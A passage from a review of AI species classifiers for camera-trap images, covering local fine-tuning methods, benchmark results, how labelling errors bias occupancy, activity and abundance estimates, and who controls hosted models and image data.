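If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training adjusts 16,000 weights, 1.6% as many. Adjusting fewer weights makes it harder for the model to memorise a few hundred photographs or to lose its earlier training.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so it can help most when the local dataset is large and do the most damage when it is small. Training from scratch discards the earlier training. In the Wet Tropics, the from-scratch model scored lower on average than the fine-tuned one, and in the Finnish bird study, a model trained only on local data needed several hundred clips per species to catch up.

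Starting from an existing network greatly reduces the number of labelled images needed. Duggan, Groleau and colleagues (2021), in *An approach to rapid processing of camera trap images*, used an average of 275 labelled images per class across 17 classes and reached up to 92% accuracy, with a mean F1 of 0.85. Earlier studies had suggested that this would take thousands of images per class.

People also have to write and test the software. *A Versatile, Semi-Automated Image Analysis Workflow for Time-Lapse Camera Trap Image Classification* (Celis, Ungar and colleagues, 2024) describes models built for cameras in Finnmark, in northern Norway, and Yamal, in Arctic Russia. The models were 92% accurate for Finnmark and 90% for Yamal, and people still had to inspect 9.2% of the Finnmark images and 3.9% of the Yamal ones. Celis and colleagues estimated that the time saved would make up for the development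 time only after 960,000 images. A project that collects 100,000 images a year would take almost ten years to reach that number, so it would do better to use existing tools.

### A new last layer for New England

In *DeepFaune New England*, Clarfeld, Gieder and colleagues (2025) adapted DeepFaune to the northeastern United States by retraining only its last layer. To choose starting weights for that layer, they ran the unmodified European model on 20 image crops from each of their 24 classes. It labelled most white-tailed deer as roe deer and most skunks as badgers, and it put both American martens and fishers in its marten family class. For 21 classes, more than half of the crops got the same European label, so the team copied that label's weights into the new class. The other three classes (opossums, humans and crops with no animal) started from random weights.

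After one pass through the training images, the model was more than 94% accurate on the validation images. The final version was 97% accurate on images from locations that had supplied no training data. However, retraining one layer took a lot of data. The dataset had 247,548 images, four-fifths of them for training, and even the smallest class had 3,543. The team had this much data because it drew on more than a dozen existing projects, and over 75% of the images were already public.

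The class for crops with no animal addresses a problem that DeepFaune-UK has with the detector's false alarms. Clarfeld and colleagues built this class from crops in which MegaDetector had detected an animal but people had not, so the classifier can reject some of those false alarms. The class had a precision of 0.88, so about one in eight of the crops the classifier rejected did show an animal or a person.

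Clarfeld and colleagues left out every species with fewer than 3,000 usable images, including mink, river otter, beaver and Canada lynx. The remaining classes cover nearly 99% of the available images from the region, so the omission hardly affects overall accuracy. But the model must still assign a mink one of its existing labels. The team warns that it may label a mink as a fisher, and recommends checking the model's labels by hand.

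### Choosing which images to label

A project that can label only a few hundred images gains little from labelling many clear photographs of deer. Active learning uses the model to help choose which images to label. The model scores all the unlabelled images, people label the ones with the highest difficulty scores, and the model trains on the new labels before scoring the rest again.

A common measure of difficulty is the gap between an image's two highest scores. An image that scores 0.46 for deer and 0.44 for boar is better to label than one that scores 0.97 for deer and 0.02 for boar. The most uncertain images are often frames from a single burst, so many methods also select for variety in image features.

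Labelling only the images the model is uncertain about misses its confident mistakes. In the invented example, a person would probably never see the muntjac that scored 0.84 as a roe deer, so a team should label some randomly chosen images too. The team also needs a separate random sample for testing, because a set of unusually hard images would make the model look worse than it is.

Lamb, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *An active learning model to classify animal species in Hong Kong*, fine-tuned a general image network on about 16,400 images in 15 groups. It was 89% accurate on its own test set but 50% accurate on independently collected images from elsewhere in Hong Kong. A second model, built with active learning, was 94.1% accurate on images from other Hong Kong sites. They didn't compare it with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen images, so the gain may come from the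 extra local labels rather than from how the algorithm chose them. F1 stayed below 0.80 for ferret-badgers, masked palm civets and a mixed class of "other animals", which had only 18 images.

Active learning can also improve a model at a single camera. The blank-image filter in Alsini's review was right only 42% of the time at a windy camera, but reached 95% after one round of labelling there. Earlier rounds had used about 50 labels per class.

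A global model can supply some of the labels for training a local one. In *Global-Local Information Fusion for Vision-Based Species Classification Models*, Laidlaw, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran a global classifier on unlabelled images, converted its output to the local label list and trained a local model on the resulting "pseudo-labels". For a local class such as "fox", one could add up the global model's scores for every fox species. Training on pseudo-labels raised the local model's overall accuracy by more than 10% on a regional dataset when few images had expert labels. Average accuracy per species didn't fall, but Laidlaw and colleagues report no gain in it, so most of the improvement was probably in common species.

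### Training on the past and testing on the next month

A real project can train a model only on past images, but tests of adapted models often mix images from the whole study period. StreamTrap, a benchmark that Jeon and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids this. It covers 546 cameras from 17 public datasets, and each camera has more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. The team divided each camera's images into 30-day intervals and merged any interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one. After each interval, they let the model train on all the labelled images so far, then tested it on the next interval.

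The starting model was BioCLIP 2, which received image crops from MegaDetector and a list of the species known at each camera. Each camera's score was balanced accuracy averaged over the intervals. Without local training, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3%. It scored above 90% at 161 cameras, where local training had little room to improve accuracy, and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

The team then compared training methods on 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies.

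| Model | Average balanced accuracy, 20 cameras (%) |
| --- | --- |
| BioCLIP 2 with no local training | 75.8 |
| Full fine-tuning on all past images | 53.2 |
| LoRA and a loss corrected for class imbalance, on all past images | 82.2 |
| The same method, trained on images from every interval | 90.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row shows an upper limit that no working project could reach, because the model had trained on images from the same months as the test images.

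Jeon and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. First, a camera's images are very unevenly divided between species. On average, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's images, or about 4,500 images, while the two rarest supplied 49 images. Second, the mix of species changes from month to month. The team measured this by adding up how much each species' share changed from one interval to the next, which gives a maximum of 2. If deer fall from 80% to 30% of the images and boar rise from 20% to 70%, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. One camera averaged 0.12 and another 0.77.

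Change over time can't fully explain why ordinary fine-tuning often failed. Even when the model was fine-tuned on images from every interval, it did worse than it had before fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras.

### Correcting for common species

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. With ordinary softmax, the loss for an image of species y is −log(e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_c)), where z_c is the raw score for species c and the sum runs over all species. When nearly every image shows a deer, the model can reduce its total loss by raising the deer score for everything. Balanced softmax multiplies each term by n_c, the number of training images of that species:

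loss = −log( n_y e^(z_y) / Σ n_c e^(z_c) )

Suppose a camera has 4,500 images of deer and 50 of foxes, and the model gives a fox image the same raw score for both species. The ordinary loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. The balanced loss includes the image counts, so it is −log(50 / 4,550), or 4.51, and training pushes much harder to raise the fox score. To give the fox a probability of one half during training, the model has to score it 4.5 higher than the deer. In use, the software leaves out the counts, but the higher fox score remains.

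LoRA and balanced softmax improved accuracy substantially only when used together. In a comparison on 20 cameras, with training images from every interval, average accuracy was 85.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.0% with LoRA alone, 85.1% with balanced softmax alone and 90.3% with both. Across all 546 cameras, the combination outperformed the model without local training at 474, while ordinary fine-tuning did so at 332.

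The test particularly suits balanced softmax because Jeon and colleagues made their test sets as even as possible between species, and balanced accuracy gives each species equal weight. In a survey where two species make up 71% of the images, a model trained with balanced softmax would probably label more deer as foxes than an ordinary model would, and its overall accuracy could be lower. It would therefore suit a project looking for foxes but not one counting deer.

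Gains also depended on how well BioCLIP 2 already did. Training on past images with both corrections raised its score by an average of 17 points at the seven of 20 cameras where it started below 70%. At the eight cameras where it started above 80%, the score didn't change on average, and it fell at four of them.

### Repairs after training

Accuracy still trailed the ceiling by about eight points, so the team tried three remedies that need no further training.

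Logit calibration adds a fixed amount, γ, to the raw scores of species that were scarce or absent in recent training images. For example, if those images included no badgers, the adapted model might score a badger photograph 6.0 for deer and 5.0 for badger. With γ = 1.5, the badger score rises to 6.5, and the model identifies the animal correctly. If γ is too large, the model starts to label deer as badgers.

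Weight interpolation mixes the original model with the adapted one. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the adapted ones, the mixture is

θ(α) = αθ + (1 − α)θ′

Setting α to 0 gives the adapted model, 1 gives the original, and 0.5 averages each weight across the two. Mixing the models keeps some of the broad knowledge that local training weakens.

The third remedy is to reuse an older version of the model, since one updated last winter may work better this winter than one updated in autumn.

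| Method, tested on 50 cameras | Average balanced accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| LoRA and balanced softmax, on all past images | 79.8 |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2 |
| With logit calibration | 83.7 |
| With the best earlier or current version | 86.1 |
| Trained on images from every interval | 87.0 |

These gains are upper limits, because Jeon and colleagues chose the value of γ or α, or the model version, that did best on each camera's test images. A project would have to choose before the next month's photographs existed, and nobody has yet shown how much of the gain would remain.

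### Deciding whether to adapt

A global model's confidence scores give some indication of whether it is already good enough for a project, but they can't replace a test on labelled images. For each camera, Jeon and colleagues averaged the highest score that BioCLIP 2 gave each image and compared this average with the model's accuracy there. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras were far from the trend.

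Deciding when to update an adapted model was no easier. The team collected cases from 80 cameras, half in which an update improved accuracy in the next interval and half in which it didn't. Updating raised accuracy from 64.6% to 89.6% when it was the right choice and cut it from 86.2% to 65.3% when it was the wrong one. Two simple rules, one based on confidence and one on how different the new images looked from the old ones, chose correctly only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

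Stopping training early has risks too. At eight cameras with more than a year of data, the team trained the model on the first part of the period, froze it and tested it on the remaining intervals. Accuracy was 76.2% with no training, 73.1% after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three-quarters. The later figures come from different months, so training may not explain the whole rise, but a project that stopped after the first quarter would have been better off with the original model.

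Models for simpler tasks may be easier to keep up to date. At the Texas watering fountains, Moallem and colleagues used a classifier that only detected whether an image contained an animal, and they retrained it when the images had changed enough. Alsini reports that the retrained classifier got every image right, though a perfect score is unlikely to last.

### Voles, bats and snails

Small numbers of local labels have worked best where the original model was close to right and one particular thing had changed.

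In *A semi-automatic workflow to process images from small mammal camera traps* (2023), Böhner, Kleiven and colleagues trained a classifier on images from an Arctic monitoring programme and retrained it as the programme added cameras. Alsini reports that the first version was 98.2% accurate in validation, but 82.1% in two new study areas and 90.7% with a new type of trap. Retraining it with 3,276 of more than 400,000 new images raised accuracy to 94.8% and 97.5%, respectively.

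The workflow accepts labels with a confidence above 0.9 without review. Retraining raised the share of labels above this threshold from 73.7% to 94.9%. For 400,000 images, that would reduce the number people need to review from about 105,000 to 20,000. Some of the accepted labels are still wrong, so COAT, the monitoring programme, has people check a subsample. COAT has since extended the cameras, which photograph voles, lemmings, shrews, stoats and weasels, to mountain regions across Norway.

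Krivek, Gillert and colleagues (2023), in *BatNet*, tested their bat identification system at six winter roosts that had supplied no training images. Its accuracy was as low as 17.8% at roosts with unusual camera positions, largely because the detector missed the bats. They then retrained the detector separately for each roost, using 25, 50, 100 or 500 boxes drawn around bats. With 500 boxes, the system was at least 95.5% accurate at all six roosts.

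The boxes had no species labels, so the people drawing them didn't need to tell one bat from another. A roost with about 600 hibernating bats can produce 30,000 images a year, and 500 boxes would cover less than 2% of those. But each roost needs its own boxes, and drawing 3,000 for six roosts is no longer a small job. Krivek and colleagues also retrained the classifier to add a fourteenth kind of bat. The retrained classifier identified the new kind with an F1 of 0.99 and stayed accurate on the original 13.

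*Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age* (Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) covers freshwater snails, a harder case because the animals themselves differ from place to place. Their shells are 2 to 4 mm long, and specialists often need dissection or DNA to separate the species. The dataset has 697 specimens of 20 species from 31 springs and streams in the Balkans. Vetter and colleagues removed the background from every photograph and added shell measurements and broad information about the site, such as the country. They left out exact coordinates because a simple model could identify every species from the location alone.

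The best version had a macro-F1 of 0.93 on sites that had supplied training specimens and 0.16 on new sites, where a simpler version scored 0.14. The best version's top three guesses still included the right species 82% of the time, which would help a specialist narrow the search. Removing the background couldn't prevent the drop, because shells of one species from two springs can differ almost as much as shells of two species.

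A few labelled specimens from the new site restored most of the lost accuracy. When the training data already included a species from four other sites, one labelled specimen was enough for good results. Species included from only one other site needed more, but five specimens were enough in both cases. Retraining took less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

This recovery may have been easier with these snails than it would be elsewhere. Every site in the dataset has only one species, and the model tended to group shells by site, so a single label can be enough to identify a whole group even if the model hasn't learned what separates the species. At a spring with two species, a project would probably need more labels. Vetter and colleagues conclude that a model trained once and then distributed to users doesn't suit this group of snails.

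### What adapted models lose

Local training improves a model on the species in the local labels, sometimes at the expense of other species. Jeon and colleagues' main test excluded species with fewer than ten images in an interval, but they put those species back into the test images for ten cameras. They also tried a harder task in which the model chose among all 1,096 labels in the benchmark instead of a camera's own list.

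| Average balanced accuracy (%), 10 cameras | Local species list | All 1,096 labels | Local list, rare species included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioCLIP 2 with no local training | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Adapted on past images | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Adapted on images from every interval | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

The model with the most local training did best on the common species but worst when the rare ones also counted, scoring more than six points below the model with no local training. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common species. The version trained only on past images did no worse than the original model, but its advantage almost disappeared.

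The second column shows how much a species list helps. Without a list, training on past images more than doubled accuracy, from 37.8% to 76.7%. The untrained model with a list reached 82.5%, so at these cameras a list of local species, which a ranger could write in an afternoon, improved accuracy more than training on past images did. The only model without a list that did better, at 86.1%, was trained on images from every interval, which no working project could do. The list only helps if it is complete, because the model can't identify a species that isn't on it.

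Fine-tuning can also harm a detector. MegaDetector's false alarms multiplied after further training on the Everglades snake images. A project can guard against some of these losses by keeping the original model, running both models on new images, and having a person check the images on which they disagree. Those images are the most likely to show a rare animal that the adapted model can no longer identify.

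## How misidentified species distort ecological estimates

Ecologists use species labels to estimate where a species lives, when it is active and how many animals there are. A classifier error that ruins one of these estimates can leave another almost unchanged, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the results are usable.

### From labels to occupancy

To estimate occupancy, ecologists divide a survey into occasions, often a day or a week long, and note whether each camera recorded the species at least once during each one. A fox that sets off a camera forty times in a week counts the same as one that sets it off once. A site's record over four weeks might be 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 marks a week in which the species was recorded.

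A zero can mean that the species was absent or that the survey missed it. The standard occupancy model separates the two with ψ, the probability that the species occupies a site, and p, the probability of detecting it on one occasion at an occupied site. If both are the same everywhere, the record 0, 1, 0, 0 has the probability ψp(1 − p)³, and four zeros have the probability

ψ(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − ψ)

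The first term covers occupied sites where the survey missed the species every week, and the second covers empty sites. Software then finds the values of ψ and p that best fit the records from all sites.

Suppose a species lives at 20 of 100 sites, and the chance of detecting it at an occupied site in a given week, p, is 0.3. A four-week survey misses it entirely at about 24% (0.7⁴) of the occupied sites, so it finds the species at about 15. The model estimates p from how often the species is detected again at those sites, then corrects for the sites it missed, which gives 15.2 / 0.76 = 20. If a classifier misses some animals and p drops to 0.2, the survey finds the species at only about 12 sites, but the corrected estimate is still 11.8 / 0.59 = 20. The estimate is less certain but not biased.

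The correction can't recover a species that the classifier never predicts. It also gives wrong estimates if the classifier misses more animals at some sites than at others, for example on open ground where animals are far from the camera, unless the model accounts for that difference.

### Why false sightings do more damage

The standard occupancy model assumes that a survey never records a species where it is absent, so a single false record makes a site count as occupied.

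Suppose a species occupies 20% of sites, each site yields 500 images of other animals, and the classifier mislabels 0.1% of those images as this species. The chance that it mislabels none of the 500 images at a site is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so 39% of the sites without the species gain at least one false record. Apparent occupancy is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.39, or about 51%, even if the survey detects the species everywhere it lives.

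A longer survey makes this worse, because each site has more chances to gain a false record:

| Images of other animals per site | Empty sites with a false record | Apparent occupancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 28% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 89% |

The standard occupancy model doesn't correct for these false records. If the 500 images come from ten weeks of 50 and the species appears in half of the weeks at occupied sites, the model estimates occupancy at about 54%. The scattered false records lower the estimated chance of detecting the species, so the model adds a few more sites where the survey would have missed it.

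These figures assume that errors are spread evenly across sites. If they all came from a tenth of the sites, perhaps those with a look-alike species, apparent occupancy would be only about 28%. But the false records would then be concentrated in the look-alike's habitat, and an ecologist could conclude that the rare species prefers that habitat.

McKibben's *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* advises ecologists estimating occupancy to leave out doubtful photographs, because common methods can allow for missed records. It says those looking for new populations of a rare species may want to keep such photographs, since a false lead wastes only a visit.

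*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared camera-trap labels from volunteers with those from AI classifiers and found that using volunteers can reduce labelling errors. In its simulations, precision was the strongest predictor of how accurate the occupancy estimates were. When precision was low, a higher detection probability made the estimates worse, probably because, at a fixed precision, more true records come with more false ones.

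### Activity and abundance

Ecologists estimate a species' activity pattern by fitting a smooth curve to the times of day at which cameras photographed it. The curve keeps its shape if a model misses the same share of animals at every hour, but a model that misses a third of them only at night makes the species look more active by day than it is.

The effect of misidentification on abundance estimates depends on the method. The random encounter model, which doesn't need to tell individuals apart, calculates density in proportion to the number of records per camera-day. If a classifier misses 20% of the animals, the estimated density falls by 20% unless someone measures the loss and corrects for it.

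Capture–recapture methods estimate population size by recognising individual animals, for example by their spots. If observers identify ten animals in one survey and ten in a second, and five are in both, the simplest estimate of the population is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. If they mistake one of those five for a new animal, the estimate becomes 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, a study of snow leopards, calls these nonexistent animals "ghosts". People made the errors in that study, and experts made a third fewer than non-experts.

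For wallabies on King Island, Anschau and colleagues used a third method, which infers abundance from how often each camera detects the species. If each animal has a 20% chance of being detected in a week, a site with one animal would have detections in 20% of weeks, and a site with five would have them in 67%. They compared a full manual review of seven weeks of images, which took three people about two weeks, with unreviewed labels at four confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the abundance estimate was very close to the one from manual review. Correctly identifying weeks without wallabies mattered more than finding every week with one, as expected if false records do more harm than missed ones. But the target was a common animal under one merged label, so the result is weak evidence about rare species.

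### Two tests with opposite results

Unreviewed labels can give good occupancy estimates too. Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* describes a study in which Daniel Thornton and colleagues ran SpeciesNet, without human review of its labels, on images from Washington State, Montana's Glacier National Park and Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve. The AI labels and expert labels led to the same conclusions about where animals occur, and which environmental factors influence them, in about 85–90% of cases.

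AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution* describes a study of about 3.8 million images from 1,227 cameras. Although about 20% of the classifications were wrong, the occupancy estimates differed from the expert-based ones by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average. The estimated effects of factors such as elevation had the same direction in 83% to 97% of cases.

Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, reached the opposite conclusion for black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in the deserts of Utah. A pretrained classifier and a version trained further on regional images both classified most images correctly, but made enough mistakes to give wrong occupancy estimates and wrong conclusions about how the animals used the land. The researchers treated labels that two people had worked on as the best approximation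 of the truth.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain this, including the number of empty frames. In the desert study, using software to remove empty frames cut the reviewing effort by 97.7%, which suggests about 40 empty frames for every image with an animal. Washington State University puts the usual share of empty frames at 60–70%, or about two for every animal image. A classifier that sometimes names an animal in an empty frame would produce far more false records in the desert.

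The studies also used different statistical methods. Thornton and colleagues used a multi-species model, which estimates all the species together and pulls the values for poorly recorded ones towards the community average. This reduces the effect of errors in a single species, but it also pulls the expert-based and AI-based estimates towards similar averages, so the estimates can agree more closely than the labels do. Lonsinger and colleagues compared results species by species.

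The automated pipeline for the three regions covered medium-sized and large mammals. It also excluded species whose mapped ranges didn't include the site, and used neighbouring frames to smooth out inconsistent labels. Rare species such as the margay, a small spotted cat, and look-alikes such as bobcat and lynx remained difficult to identify. An average difference of 0.05 in estimated occupancy is small for a species that occupies half of the sites, but it would double the estimate for one that occupies 5%.

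*Which camera-trap images to review* (Tabak, 2026) tested SpeciesNet on four fully labelled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Occupancy estimates from its unreviewed labels differed from those of a full review by an average of 0.06 to 0.12 where it could generally recognise the animals, but by 0.24 in Malawi. SpeciesNet also performed worst in Malawi in Fergus's African test. Even in the surveys with smaller errors, it missed Canada lynx and nyala, a southern African antelope, and averaging over species largely hides these failures.

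### Training data and false habitat effects

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, deliberately made classifiers worse and measured how the ecological estimates changed. They used 82,300 labelled images from 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from 148 cameras around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They tried four networks, mislabelled 1% to 50% of the training images, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size. Most of the wrong labels were species that iNaturalist users often confuse with the correct one.

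The choice of network made almost no difference to the ecological results. The estimated number of species at each camera, which needs only one correct label per species, was robust to 10% wrong labels and to the loss of half the training images. With more than 10% wrong labels, the classifiers were less confident, so more of their predictions fell below the 70% confidence threshold that Bevan and colleagues applied, and the rarer species disappeared from the results.

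Estimates for single species were less reliable. In Kenya, the classifiers' labels consistently showed that elephants and zebras were more likely to occupy sites far from human infrastructure, as the expert labels did. For Grant's gazelle, the expert labels gave little evidence that distance from infrastructure had any effect, but labels from several classifiers showed a strong one. The classifiers seem to have confused Grant's gazelle, which had 543 training images, with the similar Thomson's gazelle, which had 5,580.

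In Nepal, expert labels showed that sambar, a large deer, occupied more of the national park than of the unprotected land outside. Labels from some deliberately degraded classifiers reproduced this difference, although those from the baseline classifier did not. As the classifiers got worse, they labelled more kinds of animals as sambar, and these false records happened to create the same pattern. No classifier's labels reproduced the pattern for nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training images.

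Activity curves mostly overlapped with the expert ones by 0.8 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, but the damaged classifiers tended to overestimate daytime activity. Classification error predicted errors in activity patterns better than errors in occupancy. When the team added wrong labels, classification error did not correlate with occupancy error, so a more accurate classifier won't necessarily give a better occupancy estimate.

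The results probably describe the best case for a local model, because Bevan and colleagues tested on later images from the same cameras, drew the boxes around the animals by hand and left out species with fewer than 20 test labels. They advise building large, clean training sets with enough images of rare species before comparing networks.

### Stricter thresholds

Raising the confidence threshold removes false records, but it works less well the more the scores of right and wrong labels overlap. In *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025) simulated scores on an unbounded scale, with true detections following a bell curve centred on 1 and false detections following one centred on −1. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold halfway between their centres loses about 2% of the true detections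 and lets through about 2% of the false ones. With a standard deviation of 1, both figures are 16%, and moving the threshold lowers one only by raising the other.

Since the overlap differs between species, each species needs its own threshold. Even so, Lonsinger and colleagues found that accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence didn't consistently improve their estimates. *Methodological choices influence ecological inference in passive acoustic monitoring* found that the choice of detector and threshold changed the conclusions about a tropical nightjar.

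Setting a threshold strict enough for a rare species also takes many labelled images. In the example above, keeping false records to 5% of the empty sites requires an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 images. A team that checked 30,000 independent images of other animals and found no errors could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Images from one camera are far from independent, so in practice the team would need more images.

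### Models that allow for false records

Statisticians have extended the occupancy model to include false records. In the simplest version, by Royle and Link, the species is recorded on each occasion with probability p₁₁ at an occupied site and p₁₀ at an empty one. In the example with 50 images a week, an error rate of 0.1% per image gives a p₁₀ of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

The records alone are not enough to tell which sites are occupied. An occupancy of 20% with p₁₁ = 0.52 and p₁₀ = 0.05 predicts the same records as an occupancy of 80% with p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.52. Users normally resolve this by requiring p₁₁ to be larger than p₁₀. That is reasonable for most species, but could be wrong for a rare deer that passes a camera once a month in a wood where the classifier mislabels a common deer as the rare one every week.

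In *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, Monchy (2025) proposes giving occupancy models outside estimates of the error rates as priors. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* suggests taking these estimates from the classifier's validation results, but notes that the share of missed animals also depends on whether the species avoids cameras. Validation on cameras the classifier was trained on would also underestimate the error rates in a new region.

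Classification-occupancy models also use the confidence scores, so they need no threshold. Ogawa and colleagues' version estimates the two bell curves and the occupancy together, and calculates each detection's probability of being real from its score and site. For example, suppose the curves are the wider ones and an occasion without a true detection has a 10% probability of a false record. At a site where the chance of a true detection is also 10%, a detection with a score of 1 has an 89% probability of being real. At an unsuitable site where that chance is 1%, the probability for the same score is 43%.

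In simulations with 50 sites and 20 occasions, this model was usually more accurate than versions that ignored missed animals, false records or both. For five farmland birds in Saxony, it fitted the BirdNET data better but was no better at predicting where human observers had found the birds. Models of this kind often do not reach stable values. They also assume that wrong labels tend to have lower scores than right ones, which may not hold for a close look-alike such as the muntjac.

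### Checking the records that count

People can remove all the false records by checking every image that the classifier labels as the rare species, which may take little work. In the example, 100 sites yield 50,000 images of other animals, but the classifier gives only about 50 of them the rare species' name. Checking these images doesn't recover the animals that the classifier missed, but the standard model can allow for those.

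Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, compared this approach with the false-record models, using recordings of howler monkeys from 58 sites in Belize. They listened to the highest-scoring 4-second clip from every third day, ten clips per site and less than 40 minutes of sound in total. Putting the confirmed records into a standard model gave an accurate estimate. The false-record models were sometimes as accurate, but their results depended on choices, such as the threshold, that the team could not reliably make in advance.

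Howler monkeys are an easy case because their calls carry more than a kilometre and people rarely mistake them for anything else. The classifier also did well in validation, with 92% precision and 85% recall. Ten clips per site might not be enough for a quiet bird that the classifier often misses.

Tabak simulated several ways of choosing which camera-trap images to review. When reviewers checked a random 25% of the images and only those were counted, the average error in occupancy was 0.16 to 0.24, worse than with SpeciesNet's unreviewed labels in most of the surveys. Starting with the images the classifier was least certain about, as in active learning, was little better. Those images can help train a classifier, but many come from weeks in which another image already shows that the species was there.

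In Tabak's procedure, people first review two capture events (groups of images from one visit) per camera. Then, for each combination of species, site and week without a confirmed record, they check the most confident suggestion. After each round, the software retrains a model on the project's confirmed labels and makes new suggestions. At first, each reviewed event confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new combinations. Once 92% to 98% of the combinations were confirmed, that number dropped below 0.2, which is when Tabak recommends stopping. By then people had reviewed 15% to 27% of the images, and the average error was 0.04 or less, including for the lynx that SpeciesNet had missed.

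Other work aims to save effort on common species or to combine human review with confidence scores. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) combines AI confidence scores with a smaller set of manual labels for white-tailed deer, which account for 56% of the 2.2 million wildlife images from a North Carolina project. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) presents a method for choosing which records people should check when an occupancy model uses continuous scores.

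A sampling procedure can still miss a species that appears only once. If one of a camera's 200 capture events shows a new invasive species, a random sample of two events has a 1% chance of including it. Later rounds help only if the model suggests the correct species.

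## Who controls the models and the data

People can check a classifier's records of a rare species, but often only another organisation can correct the classifier itself. A project depends on that organisation if it couldn't quickly replace what the organisation provides. This dependence is determined by who chooses the label list, runs the computers, holds the images, sets prices and licences, and can fix errors. A project can control some of these but not others.

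### How outside control can leave regional errors in place

Whoever trains a model decides which animals it can identify. DeepFaune's partners are French, and its single "squirrel" label is a far bigger problem in Britain than in France. Fergus could replace that label only because the DeepFaune team publishes the model's weights. A project that uses a hosted service, which runs the model on its own computers, has to persuade the host to add a label.

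The host also decides which version of the model runs. Wildlife Insights, the platform whose users supplied many of SpeciesNet's training images, still describes its model on its help pages as covering 732 species and trained on 11.6 million images, while SpeciesNet has 2,498 labels. From the help pages alone, a project couldn't tell whether the model that processed its photographs had a label for a particular local animal. If the host changes the model halfway through a survey, the change in labels can make a species seem to spread or vanish.

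People who hold a model's training images can search them for the cause of an error. Fergus can't publish most of the sources behind DeepFaune-SSA, his African model, because projects shared their images under agreements that don't allow it. If the model labels a reserve's aardvarks as giant pangolins, the reserve can train it further on its own photographs, but it can't search the original training images for mislabelled aardvarks.

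Licences can prevent some users from using the better regional model. DeepFaune-SSA's weights are for non-commercial use only, while SpeciesNet's licence permits commercial use. A safari company may therefore have to use SpeciesNet, which correctly identified far fewer animals in Fergus's African test.

Global providers do fix regional errors. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that when WWF Australia used Wildlife Insights to track wildlife recovery after bushfires, the system at first identified wombats as pigs and kangaroos as deer. It later became more than 90% accurate on these species, with a training set of 4 million images of more than 150 Australian animals. A village group with 2,000 photographs of one forest antelope would probably wait longer for a correction.

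### The retirement of Conservation AI

Conservation AI was a hosted service that Fergus's research group at Liverpool John Moores University developed. Cameras with a mobile connection emailed each photograph to the service, which classified it on servers in the United Kingdom and emailed the partner an alert if it showed a species of interest.

Fergus describes how partners in Africa used these alerts. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, about ten cameras were used to detect giant pangolins, and an alert arrived within four minutes of a detection. In Kenya, rangers used alerts from about 40 cameras to find and tag newborn calves of the mountain bongo, a rare antelope. At the Welgevonden reserve in South Africa, 27 cameras sent 37,900 images between May 2022 and February 2023, despite a weak mobile signal and elephants that destroyed some cameras.

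The group has since retired the service. Fergus cites this as an example of how central hosting makes field work depend on one institution's infrastructure and funding. Three sites that had used the service, one in Wales and two in Kenya, replaced it with his group's new software, Trap Tracker RT. None of the three African projects described above is among the software's five current users, though they may have found other systems. The South African deployment had ended before the service was retired. The documented harm is that partners had to change systems because of a decision made in Liverpool. Fergus doesn't report how long any site went without alerts or whether any animals died as a result.

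Every partner had to approve the transfer of its images abroad, and the group blurred or removed pictures of people. No partner refused, but several organisations decided against the service after a first meeting. They didn't always say why, but Fergus suggests that sending images out of the country may have been one reason.

### Trap Tracker RT and the paths that images take

Trap Tracker RT runs on a computer that the field organisation owns. Owning the computer doesn't by itself keep the images local, because they still have to reach it and the alerts have to leave it.

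| Set-up | Who handles the images | Who handles the alerts | Work for the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service, such as Conservation AI | Mail provider, then a foreign server | Foreign server and mail provider | Least |
| Trap Tracker RT with an online mailbox | Mail provider | Mail provider | Opening a mail account |
| Trap Tracker RT, fully local | Nobody outside the site | A mail server on site, then any route the project chooses | Running a file server, a mail server and a network link for the cameras |

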